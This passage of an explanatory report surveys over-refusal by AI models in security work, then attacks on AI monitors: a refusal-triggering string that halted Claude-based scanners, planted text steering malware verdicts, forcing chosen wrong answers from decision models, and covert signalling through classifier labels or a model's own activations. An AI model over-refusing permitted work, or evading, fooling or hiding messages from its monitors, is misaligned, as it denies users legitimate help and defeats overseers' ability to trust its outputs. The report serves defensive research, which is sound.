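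clawtom (2026), in *The Refusal String Attack*, gives an example from the victim's side. clawtom is an AI agent built on Claude that ran scheduled tasks, one of which involved reading its own Wikipedia talk page. Someone posted the string there, and each run that fetched the page then stopped without an error message. Finding the cause took twelve hours, partly because the logs recorded usage policy violations, which suggested that the agent itself had done something wrong.

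clawtom compares the string to EICAR, a harmless test file that antivirus programs flag on purpose so that people can check they work. The comparison shows why the string was riskier. An antivirus program that finds EICAR can quarantine that one file and carry on scanning, whereas Claude stopped processing everything else in the conversation as well.

Aphyr, a blogger tired of AI-generated spam, put the string on every page of his site to keep Claude from reading it. Frichette warned that a customer of a shared service could use the string to halt a bot that checks their account for violations. Olejnik described a submitted document that contains the string and so ends an automated assessment before its checks run. If the software then records no problems, the attacker has made the compliance check miss any violations, as with a malware scan.

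By May 2026 Anthropic had changed Claude so that the string no longer had this effect. Software could already block it by finding and replacing the exact characters before Claude read the text, which is how clawtom's developer fixed the agent. A month later, the Hades attackers used ordinary sentences. They can reword these indefinitely, so searching for one fixed string wouldn't help.

### Conventional detection and proposed fixes

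The planted text had no effect on tools that don't interpret comments as language. Socket lists several that still worked, including pattern matching, checks for random-looking data, and rules about what a program does when it runs. Endor Labs' *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens* reports that the attackers uploaded all six biology packages in under a minute using Bun, a program for running JavaScript. Using Bun was an immediate warning sign, since Python developers normally use Python's own tools. Endor Labs quarantined all six packages within 30 minutes of publication.

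Conventional tools can also miss malware. Some Hades packages hid the trigger in compiled code, where a scanner that reads only Python source would not find it. This is one reason to keep using language models alongside conventional tools. Most proposed fixes try to make the models harder to interrupt.

One defense is to parse each file before a model reads it. A parser can separate comments from code, so software can remove the comments or pass them on separately. The preprocessor *CASHEWS* parses package source this way. Stripping comments would have removed the text in Hades, but an attacker could move the same text into a string that the program uses. Deleting that string could also delete evidence.

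Cohen and Zscaler both recommend marking the file as untrusted, so that the model examines it without following any instructions in it. This should help more against text that asks for a "clean" report than against text that causes a refusal. Cohen notes that the safety layer evaluates the entire input at once, and labeling the forbidden text does not remove it from the input. Even against persuasion, warnings help only partly. *ALIBI* (2026) planted cover stories in malware, and 42.9% of samples still got a benign verdict when the model was instructed to be suspicious of such text. *ALIBI* recommends keeping facts that a parser has verified separate from anything the file's author wrote.

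Planted text can also count as evidence against the file. In *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, Fetterman (2026) examined 84 malware samples from four families that tried to influence AI analysis, and found that the best techniques steered the outcome in about 35% of test runs. He points out that the text has to be readable to affect a model, so defenders can search for it. A match would be a useful extra signal, although a security researcher's harmless test files might contain similar text.

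The simplest and most important fix is to stop software from counting a refusal as a pass. Both Cohen and Zscaler say it must never do so. If the model doesn't finish, the file should go to conventional analysis, a sandbox or a person. This removes the attacker's reward without changing the model.

### Are strict refusals to blame?

Some security researchers blame AI providers for making models too cautious. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 real examples from a student competition in defending computer networks. Models refused legitimate requests containing security-sensitive words 2.72 times as often as requests with the same meaning in neutral words, and refused 34.3% of malware analysis tasks. Nobody had planted anything in these requests to trigger refusals. An August 2026 newsletter from Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, argued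 that refusals can halt an investigation and give an intruder time to finish, so defenders should be able to set their own limits.

Others put the fault in the software around the model. Frichette wrote that the test string was "not a vulnerability in Claude itself" but a risk in how developers put untrusted text into prompts. This is mostly right about why malware gets past a scanner that refuses to read it, because a pipeline that installs an unchecked package after a refusal would also install one after a timeout or a crash.

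Even a well-designed pipeline loses the model's analysis whenever the safety layer intervenes. Malware authors can trigger the safety layer with almost no effort, and they are likely to do so for scrambled files, which models read better than fixed rules do. Cohen's results suggest this loss is avoidable, because several models read the same file to the end. Letting defenders relax the safety layer would help, but the provider would have to verify their identity, since malware authors would also want that permission.

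## Choosing any answer a decision model can give

A decision model always returns one of the answers on its list, so an attacker can't stall a pipeline by making it refuse to answer. Vendors present this as a safety feature. But the list also includes every wrong answer an attacker might want, so the attacker only has to influence which one the model picks. In October 2026, Birur and colleagues measured how many of the listed answers an attacker can make a model give for a single record. They know of no earlier measurement of full control over decision models.

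### What a fixed list of answers guarantees

A program that calls an ordinary language model gets text back, which might be a refusal or a badly formatted answer. Decision models avoid this problem. Besides answering yes/no questions and rating severity, as it does in its moderation policy, JEV can choose one option from a list, as TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* explains. It returns an overall confidence with each choice and rating.

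Almeida (2026), in *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, told developers that JEV "can't hallucinate" and never makes a type error, meaning that it never returns a kind of value the program did not ask for. The post suggests using JEV as a guardrail and to detect jailbreaks. Vercel's *Jev is the fastest-adopted model in AI Gateway history* reports that the share of teams using JEV in its first 24 hours on Vercel's service was more than twice that of any other recent model.

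The format guarantee spares developers some work, but a valid answer can still be wrong. One task in the experiment by Birur and colleagues was to decide whether a string found in public code was a live credential, such as a password or key. For one real credential, they needed only 15 to 18 queries to each of the seven models to find added text that made that model answer "placeholder or test". JEV 1.13 and JEV 1.14 gave that answer probabilities of 0.84 and 0.80. The code and the credential were unchanged, and the answer was in the right format every time. A company relying on that answer would have left a leaked credential active.

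### How the experiment measured control

Birur and colleagues tested four vendor-hosted models: JEV 1.13, JEV 1.14, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna and Cloudflare's clef. They ran three others on their own machines: decider-4b, strands-2B and GLiNER2.5, a compact classifier with a different architecture from the rest.

The experiment used 15 records from each of 16 tasks in a public benchmark, 240 in total. Two of the tasks were moderation tasks, which asked whether a message was an attack and whether a comment was toxic. Most of the others were ordinary office decisions, such as which team should handle a complaint or what type of clause a contract contains. Each task had a list of two to nine possible answers. Each wrong answer on each record was a separate target, making 990 record-and-target pairs. The attacker could add text to one field of the record and could see only the model's answer and probabilities.

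They used five measures. All but accuracy under attack leave out records that the model got wrong before anyone attacked it.

- Targeted success is the share of record-and-target pairs on which the attacker obtained the chosen wrong answer.
- Reachable share is the average fraction of a record's wrong answers that the attacker obtained.
- Full control is the share of records on which the attacker obtained every wrong answer.
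- Accuracy under attack is the share of all 240 records that the model answered correctly and on which every attack failed.
- Threshold exposure applies when a person reviews every answer whose probability is below some threshold $\tau$. Of the pairs where the original answer reached $\tau$, it is the share that the attacker moved to the chosen wrong answer with a probability that also reached $\tau$.

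These measures can differ a lot on the same results. Suppose a model answers two records correctly, and the first has one possible wrong answer while the second has eight. The attacker obtains the one wrong answer on the first record and four of the eight on the second. Targeted success is 5 out of 9, or 56%. The reachable share is the average of 100% and 50%, which is 75%. Full control is 50%, and accuracy under attack is zero.

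### Results for seven models

| Model | Accuracy before attack | Targeted success | Mean reachable share | Full control | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV 1.14 | 99.2% | 31.6% | 36.9% | 20.2% | 39.6% |
| JEV 1.13 | 98.3% | 36.6% | 41.2% | 21.9% | 35.0% |
| strands-2B | 90.4% | 57.3% | 64.6% | 39.6% | 10.8% |
| clef | 95.4% | 69.1% | 69.3% | 37.6% | 8.7% |
| decider-4b | 90.8% | 78.9% | 78.1% | 58.5% | 8.3% |
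| gpt-6-luna | 95.0% | 88.2% | 90.7% | 77.2% | 1.7% |
| GLiNER2.5 | 65.0% | 99.4% | 99.4% | 98.1% | 0.0% |

Even on the most resistant model, the attacker obtained a specific wrong answer on nearly a third of pairs and every wrong answer on a fifth of records. On gpt-6-luna, an attacker who tried every wrong answer obtained at least one on all but 4 of the 240 records.

Accuracy on ordinary records predicts these results poorly. The accuracies of clef and gpt-6-luna differ by less than half a percentage point, but their targeted success rates differ by 19 points. Those of strands-2B and decider-4b differ by 22 points. GLiNER2.5 is harder to compare with the others because it got a third of the records wrong before any attack, and the attack rates cover only the rest.

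Targeted success doesn't settle full control either. Attacks on clef succeeded more often than attacks on strands-2B, but the attacker fully controlled slightly fewer of clef's records. The number of wrong answers on each record explains much of this:

| Model | Full control with 1 wrong answer | With 2 | With 4 | With 5 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV 1.14 | 8 of 30 | 21 of 44 | 17 of 59 | 2 of 105 |
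| JEV 1.13 | 9 of 29 | 24 of 44 | 18 of 59 | 1 of 105 |
| strands-2B | 22 of 29 | 33 of 38 | 18 of 48 | 13 of 102 |
| clef | 24 of 30 | 21 of 44 | 16 of 57 | 27 of 103 |
| decider-4b | 16 of 30 | 32 of 37 | 28 of 49 | 51 of 101 |
| gpt-6-luna | 27 of 28 | 37 of 43 | 46 of 54 | 66 of 103 |
| GLiNER2.5 | 16 of 16 | 22 of 22 | 22 of 25 | 93 of 93 |

When the list of possible answers was long, the attacker could almost never make JEV give each one. But safety monitors tend to have short lists, and JEV did much worse on those. The attacker fully controlled 27% of JEV 1.14's two-answer records and 48% of its three-answer records. The overall figure of 20.2% is therefore probably too low for a typical monitor, though the tasks with short lists may also have been easier to attack for other reasons.

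Birur and colleagues work for Enkrypt AI, an AI security business owned by Anaconda, so they have a commercial interest in showing that decision models need protection. They used a public benchmark and named the models they tested, which makes it easier for others to check the results. Fifteen records per task is too few to compare individual tasks precisely. The rates are lower bounds because they cover only one method of attack.

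### Do successes cluster on the same records?

If each attack on a record succeeded or failed independently, targeted success would be enough to predict full control. On gpt-6-luna, an attacker would obtain all of five wrong answers with probability

$$0.882^5 \approx 0.53$$

The observed share on records with five or more wrong answers was 66 of 103, or 0.64. This suggests that if one wrong answer is reachable on a record, the others are more likely to be reachable too.

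The comparison is rough, because the 103 records have five to eight wrong answers each, and the 88.2% is an average over lists of every length. The published counts allow a better estimate. The shorter lists had 330 pairs, and the full-control counts imply that the attacker succeeded on 285 to 315 of them. That leaves 523 to 553 successes on the 620 pairs from longer lists, a rate of 84 to 89%. If successes were independent, we would expect the attacker to fully control 37 to 51% of those records, given their mix of list lengths. The observed 64% is well above that range.

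Some tasks were much easier to attack than others, which may explain the clustering. This difference would produce clustering even if attacks on records within each task were independent. Whatever the cause, multiplying success rates underestimates the rate of full control here.

### Safeguards designed for ordinary mistakes

Operators can check the model's answers by sending uncertain ones to a person, asking a second model, or auditing a random sample. All three safeguards work well against accidental mistakes, but an attacker can undermine each of them.

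#### Confidence thresholds

Waehner (2026), in *Jev by TypeSafe AI in Workflow Orchestration and Process Intelligence*, describes a typical arrangement where answers with high confidence take effect automatically, those with medium confidence go to a language model, and those with low confidence go to a person. This arrangement relies on mistakes having low confidence, as ordinary mistakes often do. Islam (2026), in *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, found that JEV was right 97.5% of the time when it reported a confidence of 1.0, and 44% when it reported between 0.6 and 0.7. JEV was overconfident at the lower scores, but a threshold would still have caught many of the errors.

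An attacker can search for wrong answers that a model gives with high confidence. A confidence threshold of 0.85 was useful against this on four models (the two JEV models, strands-2B and clef), where Birur and colleagues turned 0.3% to 4.9% of confident decisions into confident wrong answers. It was much less useful on the other three, where they changed about one in five confident decisions on decider-4b and gpt-6-luna, and nearly nine in ten on GLiNER2.5.

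Even the good results may be too optimistic, because the attack stopped as soon as it got the chosen answer and didn't try to raise that answer's probability. Someone who knew the threshold could keep trying to push the probability above it. On the credential in the earlier example, JEV 1.13 gave the wrong answer a probability only 0.01 short of 0.85.

The decisions a model is most sure of are not always safer either. Birur and colleagues grouped decisions by how far the correct answer was ahead of the closest alternative before the attack. On JEV, targeted attacks succeeded 62% of the time when the lead was smallest and 21% when it was largest. On gpt-6-luna, they succeeded between 84% and 92% of the time in every group.

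Li and colleagues got seven harmful requests past JEV's moderation with one added sentence. A threshold would also have caught all seven, but the team had not tuned its text to keep confidence high either.

A threshold also lets attackers overload reviewers. When attacks failed to produce the chosen answer, they still pushed the correct one below 0.85 in 66 to 91% of cases, depending on the model. Suppose a service makes 10,000 decisions a day and reviews the 500 with the lowest confidence. An attacker who submits 1,000 altered records without changing any answers could add 660 to 910 items to the queue. Raising the threshold would let fewer wrong answers through but send more items to review.

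Li and colleagues had less success with flooding. They added one fixed sentence to harmless requests, and the share of these requests that three GLM language models failed to pass rose from 9–12% to 19–31%. The effect on JEV was no larger than JEV's normal variation. Birur and colleagues tailored their text to each record, which probably explains part of the difference. They also set an easier test for the attack, which only had to make a correct answer less certain, whereas Li and colleagues' attack had to make the model treat a harmless request as suspicious.

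#### Second opinions

A second model helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. All seven models were initially correct on 641 of the 990 pairs, and the attacker got the chosen wrong answer from every model on 72 of them. If the models failed independently, multiplying the attacker's overall success rates against the seven models would predict about 20 such pairs, so the models tended to fail on the same pairs.

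Birur and colleagues searched separately against each of the seven models and could use different text each time, so their results don't show that one altered record would fool all seven. An attacker facing two models at once needs text that works on both. They also report that no pair resisted all seven models, but GLiNER2.5 alone failed on 99.4% of its pairs, so this finding has little bearing on whether adding a well-chosen second model would help.

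#### Sample audits

Random audits are good at estimating how often a model makes mistakes. If a model is wrong on 5% of 10,000 decisions, an audit of 200 will find about 10 errors. But an attacker may need to forge only a few particular decisions. If the attacker adds five forged decisions to the 500 ordinary errors, the error rate barely changes, and the audit has only about a 10% chance of including any of the five.

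An auditor who happened to read one would probably notice something odd, because the added text was not hidden. Audits would be more useful if they focused on decisions that someone outside the company had a reason to influence, such as closing a complaint or dismissing a security warning.

### The effect of the interface and of reasoning

OpenAI offers gpt-6-luna through its Decisions API, which returns a probability for each option, and through an ordinary chat interface. Birur and colleagues attacked the model through both, using the same records and answers in each. In the chat version, they told the model to reply with only the letter of an option, and they could turn on reasoning, which lets the model work through the problem before it answers.

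| Interface | Targeted success | Full control | Accuracy under attack | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions API | 88.2% | 77.2% | 1.7% | $0.0067 |
| Chat, no reasoning | 76.5% | 45.2% | 7.5% | $0.0478 |
| Chat, low reasoning | 61.3% | 36.0% | 14.2% | $0.0593 |
| Chat, high reasoning | 59.9% | 33.1% | 17.1% | $0.0603 |

The interface designed for decisions was easier to attack. But in both interfaces the model chose from a fixed list, so the results don't show that a fixed list weakens a model. The interfaces differed in their instructions, in whether the model saw the names of the options, in how it reported probabilities and in how it produced an answer. Birur and colleagues could not separate the effects of these differences. They inferred that both interfaces used the same model only from the matching model names.

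Switching to chat would also have drawbacks for the operator. The chat interface gives no probabilities, so Birur and colleagues had to ask each question nine times and count the answers. These counts are a crude basis for a threshold, and asking repeatedly removes much of the price advantage of a decision model.

Within the chat interface, reasoning reduced targeted success by 15 to 17 points. This is a cleaner comparison because little else changed, and it gives some direct support to Zhang and colleagues' suspicion that reasoning protects a model from planted text. Increasing the amount of reasoning further added little protection. One of the fixed texts that Birur and colleagues tried even succeeded more often with reasoning (44.8%) than without it (36.1%).

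### Hiding probabilities and limiting queries

Attackers can use a model's probabilities to tell whether a change to the input brings them closer to the answer they want, much as image forgers measure their distance from a listed hash. An operator might therefore show outsiders only the final decision, or limit how many attempts they get.

#### What hidden probabilities cost an attacker

Birur and colleagues have indirect evidence that the probabilities help. Some pairs gave the attacker almost no feedback at first, because the model gave one answer a probability of at least 0.99 and the chosen answer less than 0.01. Targeted success on these pairs was much lower for three of the models:

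| Model | With useful feedback at the start | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| JEV 1.13 | 62% | 26% |
| strands-2B | 60% | 11% |
| clef | 70% | 47% |
| gpt-6-luna | 89% | 88% |

But the models were also most confident in these decisions, and that alone might have made them harder to change. Birur and colleagues did not repeat the attack with the probabilities hidden.

Li and colleagues did compare attacks with and without the probabilities, using a much smaller search of at most eight queries per request. On JEV, the attack succeeded on 5 of 50 requests with the probabilities and 4 of 50 without them. On GPT-6 Astra, it succeeded on 11 with them and 14 without, so hiding the probabilities did not make the attack less successful. Hiding them did slow the attack slightly on JEV, where a success took a median of six queries instead of four.

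With so few successes, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. The search was also so short that it had little opportunity to use feedback. Hiding the probabilities may be more effective against a longer search like that of Birur and colleagues, but nobody has shown this.

#### What a query limit would stop

The median successful attack took 17 to 72 queries and cost between $0.002 and about $0.02, depending on the model. The campaign against all seven models cost $32.27. Full control costs more because each wrong answer needs a separate search, but at these prices eight searches would cost well under a dollar.

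A strict query limit could stop many of these attacks. For the models other than GLiNER2.5, between 52% and 79% of successful attacks needed more than 18 queries. A limit of 18 queries per target would have prevented those, provided the attackers had no other way to experiment. A loose limit would achieve much less. Birur and colleagues point out that 60 queries spread over a day can look like ordinary traffic.

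Birur and colleagues also tested attacks that need no search, using nine fixed texts and one query for each text and target. The average rate at which a text produced the chosen answer ranged from 6.3% on JEV 1.14 to 33.1% on GLiNER2.5. An attacker who tried all nine texts for every wrong answer would reduce JEV 1.14's accuracy from 99.2% to 55.0%, and gpt-6-luna's from 95.0% to 6.7%.

The larger weakness of both defences is that they cover only the operator's own system. Anyone can buy access to JEV or download an open model, see all the probabilities, and search in private before submitting any altered record. Li and colleagues ran their whole search against JEV in about 200 seconds for $0.05, while the same search against GPT-6 Astra took about 1,600 seconds.

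Practicing in private works best when the attacker can copy the operator's setup. When Birur and colleagues took text tuned on gpt-6-luna's Decisions API and reused it in chat, it produced the chosen answer only 28% of the time, even though the underlying model was apparently the same. An operator who keeps the exact questions and answer descriptions secret might get similar protection, but neither study tested this, and many operators use the vendor's published questions.

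### Why the task matters

Li and colleagues compared JEV with seven other judges: two GPT models, three GLM models, Llama Guard 3 and Prompt Guard 2. The four tasks were moderating requests, detecting planted instructions, choosing an AI agent's next action and detecting phishing. The guard models could not be used for all four.

JEV did best at moderation. Eight forged additions to its input let no harmful requests through. One added sentence moved 7 of JEV's 79 flagged requests (9%) to "pass". The same sentence moved 54% and 56% of the requests flagged by the two GPT models, and between 15% and 28% of those flagged by the GLM models. Some of these passes may have been correct rather than forced misses, because the sentence also changed what the message was asking for.

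JEV's lead was also narrower than it looks. Its average severity score, on a scale from 0 to 3, fell from 2.53 to 2.23 when Li and colleagues used only part of that sentence. The policy blocks at scores of 2 and above, so slightly stronger wording might have had much more effect.

Phishing was harder to catch. Even without an attack, JEV missed more of it than the GLM models did, and some forgeries that had failed in moderation worked here. The table shows the results for the combination that was most effective against JEV. The last column gives the share of all phishing emails that each judge would still catch.

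| Judge | Caught without attack | Share of those missed under attack | Caught under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 62% | 29% | 44% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64% | 33% | 43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61% | 28% | 44% |
| Three GLM models | 77–81% | 8–11% | about 69–75% |

JEV's 29% is based on only 62 emails, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 40%. All the emails came from a single English-language collection.

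Li and colleagues suggest that JEV resists attack when it has a clear rule to check, as in moderation, and is weaker when it has to weigh many clues, as with phishing. Birur and colleagues explain their own results differently. They found JEV most resistant when the record settled the answer. Attacks succeeded 3 to 9% of the time when it sorted complaints or identified contract clauses. All seven models did badly when several answers were plausible, as when they had to guess from a bug report which file a programmer had changed. Targeted attacks there succeeded 83% to 100% of the time.

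The second explanation fits the evidence somewhat better. Sorting complaints takes overall judgement rather than a simple rule, yet JEV did it reliably under attack. A phishing email is written to look legitimate, so the record is ambiguous even before anyone adds text to it. This is still a guess, because the evidence covers only one phishing collection and 15 records per task. It is also unclear what counts as an error on the bug reports, since a person who saw only the report might find the added text persuasive too.

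The same differences help explain why published attack rates for JEV vary so widely. Birur and colleagues cite results ranging from 1.8% in a study of AI agents to 73% in one that targeted whichever wrong answer JEV already rated most likely. Targeting that answer is easier than obtaining each wrong answer in turn.

Results can also change with a software update. On 981 pairs that both versions of JEV answered correctly before the attack, 107 attacks worked only on version 1.13 and 57 only on version 1.14. The update was an improvement overall, but many of the new failures came from one task, sorting companies by industry. A customer who used JEV mainly for that task could have been worse off after the update.

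## Sending messages through a classifier's labels

An attacker who forces a monitor to give a wrong answer usually wants the decision that follows from it. But an attacker who doesn't care about the decision can use the monitor's answers as an alphabet to send a message to anyone who sees them.

### Lampson's confinement problem

The idea comes from Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). Lampson imagined a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants to stop it from passing that data to the program's owner. Forbidding the program to send messages or write files is not enough. The owner sees the customer's bill for each use, so the program can encode data in the amount charged. It can also vary how heavily it uses the computer, and a second program can detect the changes in speed.

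A confined program may be able to send messages even if it can only read files. Some systems stop anyone from writing to a file while another program has it open. On these systems, the confined program can hold a file open to signal a 1 or close it to signal a 0, and the receiving program reads the bit by trying to open the same file.

A message can therefore travel through any effect that one party causes and another observes, even if the effect is small and unreliable. Lampson points out that suitable coding will get the message through as long as the effect is not zero, though perhaps very slowly.

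A sender can use a monitor's reports to pass a message to a receiver. The sender submits items, and the receiver watches something that depends on the reports, such as a log, a warning label beside a post, or the post's removal. This channel is most useful when the receiver can't see the items, because otherwise the sender could hide the message in the items themselves. For example, a company might forbid a program to contact the outside world but send the monitor's alerts about it to an outside security firm.

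A sender needs only two distinguishable reports from the monitor to send a message in binary. To send a 0, the sender submits a harmless item that the monitor passes. To send a 1, the sender submits a harmless item altered to force an alarm. Since both items are harmless, this works even if the monitor can't be forced to miss harmful ones.

The sender could transmit a message without attacking the monitor, by submitting something harmful for each 1. If the monitor were perfectly accurate, the message would arrive without error. Forced alarms, though, let the sender avoid handling harmful material, and a reviewer who opens the flagged items finds only what look like ordinary false alarms.

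### How many bits fit in a report

The capacity of a channel is the highest average number of bits per use that good coding can deliver with as few errors as desired. Suppose a yes/no monitor flags 90% of the items that the sender alters to force an alarm and 1% of the harmless items that the sender leaves alone. If the sender alters a share $q$ of the items, the monitor flags a share $y = 0.01 + 0.89q$ of them. The capacity is

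$$C = \max_q \left[ H(y) - (1-q)\,H(0.01) - q\,H(0.9) \right]$$

where $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ measures the uncertainty of a yes/no event with probability $p$. The first term is the total uncertainty about the next report, and the other two subtract the part that comes from the monitor's unpredictability. The best choice is to alter about 47% of the items, which gives

$$C \approx 0.984 - 0.262 = 0.72 \text{ bits per item}$$

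At that rate, a 128-bit encryption key takes about 180 items. Reaching the limit requires long, complex codes, but a simple one works fairly well. The sender can use two items for each bit, or 256 for the key, and the receiver can read any alarm in a pair as a 1. The receiver then misreads 1% of the 1s and 2% of the 0s. A sender with a private copy of the monitor can test every item first and discard any that get the wrong label, which raises the rate to a full bit per item.

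With $m$ possible answers and full control, the ceiling rises to $\log_2 m$ bits per item, or 3 bits for eight answers. If the sender gets the intended answer only 90% of the time, and failures are spread evenly over the other seven answers, the capacity is

$$C = \log_2 8 - H(0.1) - 0.1\log_2 7 \approx 3 - 0.47 - 0.28 = 2.25 \text{ bits per item}$$

An even spread of failures is the worst case for the sender, so any other pattern with the same failure rate lets the sender transmit at least this much information.

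With full control, the sender also no longer depends on what an item contains. A sender who can only force alarms needs a supply of harmless items that the monitor would otherwise pass, but one with full control can make any item carry any part of the message, including items they would have submitted anyway. Against JEV, attackers rarely achieved full control of a record with a long list of answers, but a sender has an easier task because they can choose a different item for each answer and keep the ones that work.

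Like the number of reachable answers, capacity is a poor guide to other kinds of damage.

### Images whose labels spell out a message

Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Embedding*, built a working system of this kind with an image classifier. The sender and receiver share the classifier in advance and use its classes as an alphabet. With ten classes, each image carries one decimal digit, or about 3.3 bits. The sender converts the message into digits and alters one photo per digit so that the classifier puts it in the matching class. The receiver runs the photos through the same classifier in order and reads off the digits. The word "hello" took eight images, and a random 100-character message took 154.

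The alterations produced the intended class in 99% of 15,400 attempts. If failures were independent, all 154 digits of the longer message would be correct on the first try only about 21% of the time. This is a minor obstacle because the sender has the classifier and can test each image and replace any that fails.

Each image can carry more information if the classifier reports more than its top class. With the top two of ten classes listed in order, there are 90 possible outputs instead of ten, which raises the maximum to 6.5 bits per image. Ghamizi and colleagues could force the order of the top seven classes, which encodes about 19 bits, for only 8 of 1,000 images.

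The classifier also acts as a key, because other classifiers usually give the altered images different labels. Random guessing would recover 10% of the digits. A classifier of the same design with different learned parameters recovered 24%, one of another design recovered 12%, and the best of 100 further classifiers recovered 37%. The paper's abstract states that an interceptor with some knowledge of the model recovers less than 13%, which understates the risk given the 24% and 37% results.

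#### One bit per label

In *Evasion Attack STeganography*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2021) later tried to fit the whole message into one image. They removed the last layer of an image classifier and turned hundreds of the numbers beneath it into yes/no labels, each carrying one bit. They tested 410 and 1,024 labels on images of 32 by 32 pixels. In the table, the pixel limit is a fraction of the full brightness range, and a similarity of 1 means the altered image looks identical to the original.

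| Pixel limit | Correct bits, 410 labels (average / best image) | Correct bits, 1,024 labels (average / best image) | Average similarity, 410 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 50.7% / 58.6% | 49.0% / 52.8% | 0.77 |
| 0.1 | 58.3% / 67.5% | 52.6% / 57.3% | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 73.1% / 82.8% | 60.1% / 66.2% | 0.53 |
| 1 | 78.2% / 86.2% | 63.9% / 69.2% | 0.31 |

Random guessing would get 50% of the bits right, so the smallest changes carried almost no information on average. The largest changes did carry a message, but they badly damaged most of the images.

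Ghamizi and colleagues propose adding redundancy to the message so the receiver can correct errors. They estimate that if a share $s$ of the bits arrive correctly, a share $2s - 1$ of the capacity remains usable, or about 297 bits for the best image with 410 labels. That estimate is probably too high. If errors are independent and the sender doesn't know in advance which labels will fail, the limit is $1 - H(s)$ bits per label, or about 173 bits for that image.

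At the average success rates in the last row, the same formula gives about 100 bits per image for 410 labels but only about 58 for 1,024, because the extra errors lose more data than the extra labels add. This is evidence against their suggestion that classifiers with more labels could carry ever more data.

Larger changes are also easier to detect. A detector trained with full knowledge of the method compared altered images with clean ones. It rated the altered image more suspicious 75% of the time at the smallest pixel limit and at least 96% of the time at every larger limit.

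In both systems, the sender and receiver had a private classifier. If they used a safety monitor instead, its operator would see every label and could read the message unless they had encrypted it or agreed on a secret code.

#### Signalling by changing the classifier

The sender can also change the classifier instead of the item. *Covert Channel Attack to Federated Learning Systems* (Costa, Pinelli and colleagues, 2021) does this in federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their data. The sender and receiver agree on an ambiguous image, such as a partly erased 8 that resembles a 3. To send the bit 1, the sender trains on that image to flip the shared model's label for it, and to send the bit 0, they keep the label the same. The receiver checks the label on their own copy of the model.

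Costa and colleagues sent ten bits through the channel but left its performance and detection to future work. Each bit takes several rounds of training, so the channel is probably slow. Hiding the monitor's logs would not block the channel, because the receiver needs only a copy of the model.

### AI models that change their own readings

The sender could also be the monitored AI system itself. Some monitors read a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. If the model could raise or lower the monitor's readings at will, it could write ordinary text while sending a message to anyone who saw those readings.

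#### Thinking about bread on request

Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, asked 25 openly available models to copy a neutral sentence while thinking about an unrelated concept, such as bread or volcanoes. They measured how strongly each model's activations expressed the concept. Every model raised this measure when told to think about the concept, and most kept it near its ordinary level when told not to.

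Most models could also follow an instruction to think about the concept at intensity 1, 2, 3 or 4. Four perfectly distinguishable levels would carry 2 bits per sentence. The real figure is probably lower, because the test checked only whether the readings were in the right order, not whether an observer could identify each level.

Models otherwise had only coarse control. They could raise the reading more reliably towards the end of a sentence than at the beginning or in the middle, and they were bad at starting or stopping at an exact point. No model could confine the change to one chosen layer (a stage of its processing).

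Kowalski and colleagues then tried simple detectors, set to a 1% false positive rate, on nine of the models. For all but the two newest model designs, the detectors flagged nearly every sentence that a model copied while thinking about the concept. These rates resemble those in the yes/no example above, so the channel could carry about 0.7 bits per sentence. But the models were following an instruction that anyone reading the prompt would notice, and the experiment did not test whether a model would send a message of its own.

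The detectors flagged only 5 to 21% of sentences when the instruction was not to think about the concept. This is weak evidence that models can hide a thought from a monitor, because the models may have stopped thinking about the concept. The concepts, such as bread, were also harmless and concrete, and thoughts about something like deception may be harder to control.

#### Steering by a score

Models do much worse when they have to learn from a numerical score. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) had four models repeat a fixed sentence 50 times. After each repetition, the model received a score based on its activations, but it was not told what the score measured. Of 120 combinations of model, dataset, layer and type of measurement, 45 showed a statistically significant effect in the intended direction. All the effects were small, less than half a standard deviation.

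Lampson observed that a small effect can still carry a message. If ordinary variation between sentences is the only noise, a shift of half a standard deviation carries about 0.04 bits per sentence, or one bit every 23 sentences.

In *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on ten models. With the words fixed, three models shifted their readings in the requested direction. The largest gap between attempts to raise a score and attempts to lower it was 1.8 points on a 100-point scale. Explaining how the score worked rarely helped. Against monitors for deception and five other concepts, one of eight models could raise the score slightly, and none lowered it on average. These models had no special training for the task, but models with such training have evaded monitors that read activations.

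#### No clear trend with capability

The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models control their activations better. In tests by Kowalski and colleagues, newer models scored lower than older ones within most families. The highest overall score, 0.54 out of 1, went to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, while GPT-OSS 120B scored only 0.06. But two models they tested at several stages of training improved, from between 0.09 and 0.23 early on to about 0.4 at the end.

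*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for Anthropic's Claude models. The trace of a concept typically differed more between the instructions "think about" and "don't think about" in earlier, less capable models. In newer ones such as Claude Opus 4.1, the trace disappeared by the final layer, so it had almost no effect on what the model wrote. A monitor reading the middle layers could therefore detect a signal that someone reading the text would miss.

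All three models that succeeded in Baldelli and colleagues' score-based test were recent. One of them, Qwen 3.6 27B, scored only 0.14 on the other benchmark. The two tests probably measure different abilities, so a low score on one gives little reassurance that a model would fail the other. None of these experiments included the strongest models of late 2026.

### Defences and what they cost honest users

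None of the studies discussed here documents covert signalling through a deployed safety monitor. The possibility is inferred from experiments with other classifiers and from Lampson's argument. Most people who want to communicate secretly have easier ways, and defences are most worthwhile where an operator has taken care to isolate a program or a person.

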